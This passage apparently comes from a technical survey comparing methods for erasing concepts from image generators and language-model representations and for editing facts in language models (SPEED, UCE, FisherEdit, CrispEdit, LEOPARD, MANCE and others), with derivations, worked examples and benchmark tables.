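SPEED removed 100 celebrities at once in five seconds. A face recognizer then identified 5.9% of the removed celebrities and 85.5% of 100 others, compared with about 90% of each before the edit. With UCE, it identified none of the removed celebrities but only 20.9% of the others.

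No study has directly compared the two null-space methods, and SPEED's results may not carry over to larger models. Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty SPACE*, removed Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion XL, whose key and value matrices have 340 million parameters rather than 19 million. An automatic check still recognized the style in 92% of images after SPEED and 86% after UCE, down from 100% before editing. Their own method, which also sets most of the weights to zero, reduced this to 72%, but it lowered recognition of Picasso's style from 100% to 58%. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, describe the same trade-off for closed-form edits in general and add that distortion accumulates when editors remove concepts one after another.

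### How researchers detect failures

Most studies use a classifier to check whether the target still appears, so the result depends on which labels count as correct. In the original UCE tests, a classifier recognized only 15.6% of the cassette player images from an unedited model. Zhang and colleagues got 78% when they also counted "tape player" as correct. Classifiers can also miss partial removal. Gandikota and colleagues found that an earlier method removed a church's crosses and tinted windows but left the building. A badly damaged model also passes a removal test easily. UCE's perfect score on the 100 celebrities came from a model whose images no longer matched ordinary captions.

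The CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, detects that kind of collapse. In the celebrity test, it fell from 26.5 to 13.5 on ordinary captions. The score is less useful for judging whether a style is gone. For Van Gogh prompts, it was 28.8 before editing, 28.1 after UCE and 26.3 after SPEED, and no particular value marks successful removal. These generators also use CLIP's text encoder, so the score may miss some errors that come from the encoder.

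Measures of image quality are useful only for concepts that should be kept, since removal is supposed to change images of the removed ones. FID compares sets of images, while LPIPS estimates how different two images would look to a person. Gandikota and colleagues used both, along with the CLIP score, as they removed more and more artists with UCE.

| Artists removed | CLIP score (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) |
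|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.3 | – | 14.5 |
| 50 | 31.2 | 0.22 | 15.1 |
| 100 | 30.1 | 0.30 | 15.1 |
| 500 | 21.1 | 0.44 | 72.4 |

Removing up to 100 artists hardly changes FID, although LPIPS shows that individual pictures change. FID can't detect when one realistic picture replaces another. LPIPS increases even if the new picture is equally good, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the pictures are worse.

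Human raters could judge partial resemblance and tell whether a changed picture is worse, but they can only look at a small sample and may disagree about what counts as an artist's style. Neither Gandikota and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report any human ratings.

All four methods cover only the images that testers chose to generate. Moon and colleagues point out that researchers have often regenerated removed concepts with unusual inputs, even in models that did well on standard prompts.

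## Edits and erasers built to hold for outputs or nonlinear readers

The guarantees so far concern the output of one edited matrix or the predictions of linear readers. Among newer methods, two fact editors are designed to limit the change in the model's output probabilities, and several concept erasers are meant to prevent nonlinear as well as linear readers from recovering the concept. All of these methods replace part of the exact algebra with approximations or training.

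### Pricing each weight change by its effect on the output

Yang and colleagues, who found that AlphaEdit's projection removes very little, proposed FisherEdit as an alternative. It measures harm by the KL divergence from the ROME section, which compares the model's next-token probabilities before the edit, p, with those after it, and averages this over some reference texts. The divergence is zero when the update D is zero. Its first derivative there is −Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = −∇Σ p(y), which is also zero because probabilities always sum to 1. The first term that remains is quadratic. If the vector u lists all the entries of D, then

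KL ≈ ½ uᵀF u, with F = E[s sᵀ].

Here s is the gradient of log p(y) with respect to the edited weights, and the average is over the reference texts and answers y sampled from the model. F is the Fisher information matrix.

An edited matrix in Llama 3 8B has about 59 million weights, so F would have more than 10¹⁵ entries. FisherEdit keeps only the diagonal, one number Fᵢⱼ for each weight, and minimizes

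‖D K1 − R‖² + ‖D Kp‖² + λ Σ Fᵢⱼ Dᵢⱼ².

The first two terms fit the new facts and protect earlier edits, as in AlphaEdit. No term mixes different rows of D, so each row has its own solution:

dᵢ = rᵢ K1ᵀ (K1 K1ᵀ + Kp Kpᵀ + λFᵢ)⁻¹,

where dᵢ and rᵢ are the rows of D and R, and Fᵢ is a diagonal matrix holding row i of the Fisher values. If every Fisher value were 1, this would be AlphaEdit's formula without the projection.

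For a single token, the gradient for the weight in row i and column j is gᵢkⱼ, where k is the key and g is the gradient with respect to the MLP's output. Because g is backpropagated through all the later layers, the Fisher values reflect how those layers respond to a change in the MLP's output. MEMIT's penalty on old outputs, by contrast, contains only the keys.

This penalty only approximates the actual change in the output. The expansion behind it holds only for small updates. In the first section's example, the unit ReLU(y − 0.5) doesn't respond near y = 0, so the Fisher value for a leak into y is zero and the penalty would allow any number of such leaks. Yang and colleagues also estimate F only once, from 1,000 MMLU exam questions, and use the exam's correct answers instead of answers sampled from the model, as the theory requires.

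Dropping the off-diagonal entries discards information about how the entries of a key vary together. Suppose the only preserved key is (1, 1), the layer has a single output, and g = 1. The update (1, −1) leaves the output unchanged, while (1, 1) changes it by 2. The full Fisher matrix gives them penalties of 0 and 4, but the diagonal version gives both a penalty of 2. MEMIT's penalty would differ between the two updates because it keeps this information, but it lacks the information about later layers that FisherEdit uses.

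### How much the Fisher values help

The table gives the average of efficacy, generalization and specificity after 975 CounterFact edits in batches of 100.

| Model | AlphaEdit, default β | AlphaEdit, best β tested | FisherEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 87.73 | 88.54 | 88.83 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.84 | 77.32 | 79.21 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 82.69 | 83.10 | 84.08 |

FisherEdit has the highest average on all three models, but tuning AlphaEdit's ridge penalty closes most of the gap on Llama 3. The remaining gap of 0.29 points is about as large as the variation between runs.

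On CounterFact, FisherEdit mostly improves generalization, although a penalty on changes to old predictions should mainly improve specificity. Yang and colleagues tested the edits on Llama 3 in three shuffled orders. FisherEdit averaged 92.7% for generalization and AlphaEdit 90.2%, while their specificity was practically the same, at 73.9% and 73.8%. Perhaps the weights that the penalty barely restricts give an edit more room to fit the new fact. The expected benefit is clearer on RippleEdits, which also tests other properties of the edited subject. FisherEdit raised specificity there from 33.4% to 42.3% on OLMo 3.

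The Fisher values carry useful information, since replacing them with random numbers lowered all three scores on Llama 3. Replacing just the largest 1% with the layer's median lowered specificity from 75.7% to 74.0%, about half the drop from making them all equal. The Fisher values also stayed fairly stable, with roughly three quarters of the top tenth still there after 1,000 edits.

The FisherEdit results cover only 1,000 edits. AlphaEdit also does well over that many edits but collapses later, so it's unclear whether FisherEdit would still work after 10,000. FisherEdit's solver also needs more computation as the list of earlier keys grows.

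### Editing in low-curvature directions

*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) starts from nearly the same quadratic form but uses the Gauss–Newton matrix, which equals F for a model with a softmax output and cross-entropy loss. FisherEdit penalizes changes in sensitive directions, while CrispEdit blocks them by training the model on the new facts with gradient descent and removing the high-curvature directions from every step. The edit itself is therefore not closed-form.

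To keep the calculation manageable, CrispEdit approximates the curvature of a weight change as a product. One factor measures how strongly the preserved keys use the input direction, and the other how sensitive the model's predictions are to the output direction. For example, the factors might be 4 and 0.01 for two key directions, and 1 and 0.001 for two output directions:

| | Common key direction | Rare key direction |
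|---|---|---|
| Sensitive output direction | 4 | 0.01 |
| Insensitive output direction | 0.004 | 0.00001 |

AlphaEdit, with its threshold of 0.02, would block the whole first column. CrispEdit blocks the largest entries until they account for a share γ of the total. The top left entry makes up 99.7% of the total, so CrispEdit blocks only that entry even at γ = 0.99. This lets an edit change the outputs for common keys if the change points in a direction that the later layers hardly use.

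Ikram and colleagues prove that CrispEdit's condition is looser than AlphaEdit's. If D K0 = 0, the model's output on the preserved inputs doesn't change, so the curvature along D is zero. CrispEdit's condition therefore allows every update that AlphaEdit's exact condition allows. Ikram and colleagues present the added flexibility as an advantage, but it weakens the guarantee from no effect at any update size to no effect to second order. The leaks into the ReLU unit above have zero curvature, so CrispEdit's condition permits them and AlphaEdit's does not. The proof covers exact null spaces, whereas both methods use thresholds.

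### CrispEdit's results

Ikram and colleagues made 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B from each of three datasets, let the model answer freely, and had another language model judge the answers. In one test the prompt used a short template with an instruction to answer the question, and in the other it contained only the question. Before editing, the model scored 73.5% on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark.

| Dataset | Editor | Success with template | Success with bare question | GSM8K |
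|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 45.5 |
| zsRE | CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 76.0 |
| CounterFact | AlphaEdit | 74.9 | 50.5 | 37.5 |
| CounterFact | CrispEdit | 79.4 | 38.4 | 76.5 |
| WikiBigEdit | AlphaEdit | 72.9 | 73.9 | 58.0 |
| WikiBigEdit | CrispEdit | 77.0 | 28.4 | 74.0 |

CrispEdit preserved general ability far better. Each GSM8K score comes from only 200 questions, but the differences are much too large for the small sample to explain. But with bare questions, CrispEdit's edits worked less often than AlphaEdit's on two of the three datasets, and the gap on WikiBigEdit was 45 points.

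The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of curvature, because CrispEdit edits layers 19 to 23 and trains on all 3,000 facts together. A cleaner test removed only the projection. After zsRE edits, plain fine-tuning reached 46.8% edit success with the template and 50.0% on GSM8K. Adding the projection at γ = 0.9 raised these to 71.2% and 73.0%. The projection therefore helps a great deal, even with the edits themselves, because a damaged model answers poorly.

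The edits did more damage to neighboring facts. In the usual CounterFact test, specificity fell from 89.4% to 55.2% with CrispEdit and to 69.1% with AlphaEdit. CrispEdit limits the average harm over a sample of Wikipedia text. A single fact about one basketball player contributes almost nothing to that average, so the model can give many wrong answers about particular subjects while the average loss barely changes.

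### The cost of a hard threshold

Yang and colleagues object that methods with hard thresholds, including CrispEdit, also remove directions that an edit needs. They tested this only on AlphaEdit and left CrispEdit out of their comparison, but Ikram and colleagues' own tests of different thresholds provide some evidence. The success rates below use the template.

| Share of curvature removed (γ) | zsRE success | CounterFact success | GSM8K after CounterFact edits |
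|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 77.4 | 45.5 | 43.5 |
| 0.7 | 80.5 | 75.7 | 72.5 |
| 0.9 | 71.2 | 79.4 | 76.5 |
| 0.99 | 37.8 | 51.6 | 76.5 |

Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 made many edits fail without improving GSM8K, which is consistent with the objection. But the hard threshold worked well with γ between 0.7 and 0.9, so the problem is choosing γ correctly. The best value also depends on the test. With bare questions, CounterFact success was higher at 0.99 (45.3%) than at 0.9 (38.4%).

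Nobody has run FisherEdit and CrispEdit under the same conditions. FisherEdit's main scores come from comparing the probabilities of two fixed answers, while CrispEdit's come from free generation, so their percentages can't show which approach is better.

### Matching whole distributions instead of means

The strongest goal for concept erasure is full independence, meaning that the erased vectors have the same distribution for every value of the concept. No reader, however complex, could then predict the concept better than by guessing. LEACE equalizes only the vectors' averages across the concept's values.

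LEOPARD, the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, tries to equalize the distributions with an orthogonal projection. It learns the projection by gradient descent, minimizing the squared maximum mean discrepancy between two classes A and B:

E[κ(a, a′)] + E[κ(b, b′)] − 2 E[κ(a, b)].

Here a and a′ are random vectors from class A, b and b′ are from class B, and κ is a similarity function that falls from 1 toward 0 as two vectors move apart. With the Gaussian similarity that LEOPARD uses, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

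The four-point example from the LEACE section shows how this differs from matching means. There X = (S + Z, S), where S is ±1.4 when Z = +1 and ±0.2 when Z = −1. After LEACE, both classes average zero, but the squared discrepancy between their S values is 0.71 (with κ = exp(−½(x − x′)²)). LEOPARD's training would detect this difference, but only a projection that deletes everything would erase Z completely. Equalizing the means requires dropping the first coordinate, and the size of the second still reveals Z. A nonlinear eraser could keep the sign of S, which is independent of Z.

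LEOPARD's training has not been proven to reach zero discrepancy, so its protection against nonlinear readers has to be measured. Small differences in the means may also remain, so a second version first applies an orthogonal form of LEACE to make the means equal. Any later projection keeps them equal, so the linear guarantee still holds on the data used for fitting. The number of dimensions kept determines how much other information is lost, and the paper finds no value that suits every case. Orthogonality preserves only the part of the distance between vectors that lies in the remaining dimensions, although the paper says it preserves the whole distance. The output has as many entries as the original vector, so it can go back into the network.

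According to *MANCE*, Akbari and colleagues' nonlinear eraser, Obliviator, computes random nonlinear features of each vector and repeatedly projects out the directions in that feature space that best predict the concept. Its output may have a different number of entries from the original vector, in which case the next layer can't use it directly.

Obliviator tries to preserve other information by maximizing HSIC, a measure of dependence, between the original and erased vectors. Simai and colleagues point out that a higher HSIC doesn't always mean more information has survived, because multiplying the erased vectors by a small number pushes HSIC toward zero without losing any information. Obliviator normalizes its vectors, which reduces this problem but doesn't generally remove it. HSIC is still a sound test of whether erasure is complete, because it is zero only for independent variables.

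### Edits that stay close to natural activations

MANCE assumes that real activations fill only a small, curved region of the space. An edit that stays in this region should damage other concepts less.

The method trains a nonlinear probe for the concept and finds, for each activation, the direction that changes the probe's prediction most. It looks up the nearest unedited activations and keeps only the part of that direction along which these neighbors vary. It then shrinks the activation's component along the remaining direction, limiting the change to a set fraction of the average distance to the neighbors. It trains a new probe every eight rounds because the new probe may detect information that the old one missed.

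MANCE has no proof that it works against all readers. It protects against readers similar to the probes it trained, but others might still succeed. The strongest version first applies LEACE and then removes two directions in which the classes' covariances differ most, which targets part of the second-order signal that survived LEACE in DINOv2. In tests on 13 language models with three concepts each, and on 40 image attributes, this version leaked less than Obliviator at the same limit on damage to other concepts. The edited activations keep their original dimension and resemble natural ones, so they are better suited to reinsertion than Obliviator's output.

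### Encoding everything except the concept

The guarantee that Simai and colleagues prove against all readers requires the encoder's output, or code, to be independent of the concept C, and the decoder to rebuild the vector X exactly from the code and C. The four-point example meets both conditions when the code is the sign of S, because the sign is independent of Z and the decoder can identify the original point from the sign and Z together.

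The proof also shows how much information such a code keeps. For any code that is a function of X and independent of C,

I(X; code) = H(X | C) − H(X | code, C).

The left side is the information the code contains about X. H(X | C) is the uncertainty about X that remains once the concept is known, and the last term is zero when the decoder is exact. An independent code with an exact decoder therefore keeps as much information about X as any independent code can, which is 1 bit in the example.

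In practice, training reduces the reconstruction error and the HSIC between the code and the concept, but neither reaches zero. Simai and colleagues use the reconstruction error to bound how much other information is lost in this imperfect case. They give no corresponding bound on how much a reader could still learn about the concept and only measure it.

The tests used the Bias in Bios biographies and probes with five hidden layers. Always guessing "male" would be right 53.7% of the time. The ranges for Obliviator include versions trained without and with profession labels.

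| Source of the vectors | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, Obliviator | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56 | 56–61 | 74 |
| GPT-2 | about 58 | 56–65 | 70 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 57 | 50–70 | 76 |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | about 63 | 66–74 | 81 |

The new method keeps more profession information at the same level of gender leakage, even though it uses no profession labels. On LLaMA, however, gender accuracy is still nine points above the majority rate, so the erasure is incomplete.

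Another of their experiments shows why a low probe score doesn't prove erasure. MiMiC, a linear method that matches class means and covariances, reduced a new probe's accuracy at detecting toxic prompts from 86.8% to 71.3%. When the researchers undid the edit with its exact inverse, a new probe scored 84.9%. Most of the information had survived the edit, but the first probe had failed to learn how to extract it.

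### Returning the result to the network

The code has 512 entries, but the next layer expects a full activation, so a decoder must map the code back to one. If the decoder receives the same concept value for every input, its output depends only on the code and is therefore independent of the concept, as the code is.

Simai and colleagues tried this in Qwen2.5 7B, decoding every hidden state as "non-toxic". They edited after the last layer because later attention partly undoes earlier interventions by reading unedited positions. The model's text became unusable, with perplexity rising from 3.44 to 2,807. Encoding and decoding without changing the concept did similar damage, so the cause was reconstruction error. A larger code trained on more positions reduced perplexity to 10.9.

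Their practical solution adds only the difference between two decoded vectors to the original state h:

h′ = h + β [d(e(h), c′) − d(e(h), c)],

where e is the encoder, d the decoder, c "toxic" and c′ "non-toxic". With β = 1, the average toxicity score of the generated text fell from 0.163 to 0.074, and perplexity was only 3.81. But h′ contains h itself, so the theorem about independence no longer applies. The usable version changes what the model writes without guaranteeing that the concept is gone.

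### What full independence costs

The identity above also gives a lower limit on the information lost in perfect erasure. A code independent of the concept C can keep at most H(X | C) of the original H(X), so it loses at least as much information as X contained about C. If the vectors come from equally many men and women and reveal gender with certainty, the loss is at least 1 bit.

That bit might be harmless if it concerned only gender, but accuracy also suffers when a useful property is correlated with the concept. In the hospital example from the LEACE section, half the patients have a chest tube, and 80% of them and 20% of the others have a collapsed lung. If the erased vectors are independent of the tube, any diagnosis computed from them must flag the same share t of both groups. The error rate is then at least 0.8 − t among patients with a tube and t − 0.2 among the others. These bounds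 average 0.3 for any t between 0.2 and 0.8, and the error is higher outside that range. No reader can therefore exceed 70% accuracy, although the diagnosis could be computed perfectly from the original vectors. After LEACE, a cut-off at 0.2 still separates sick from healthy without error, but the result also carries information about the tube.

Even a code that keeps as much information as possible may be useless for the task. Suppose the code records only whether the diagnosis and the tube agree, meaning that the patient has both a collapsed lung and a tube, or neither. They agree for 80% of patients in each group, so the code is independent of the tube. A decoder given both the code and the tube recovers the diagnosis exactly, so the theorem's conditions hold. But half of the patients in whom they agree have a collapsed lung, as do half of the others, so the code alone provides no information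 about the diagnosis.

Simai and colleagues acknowledged the conflict and measured it on artificial data with three hidden quantities, one of which they made increasingly dependent on the concept. Probes for the concept stayed at chance throughout. The two independent quantities remained almost perfectly recoverable, while the third became gradually harder to recover. The conflict also occurs with real data in the toxicity experiment, where a prompt's topic alone predicts toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. An eraser that reduced every reader to chance would therefore also have to remove some information about the topic.
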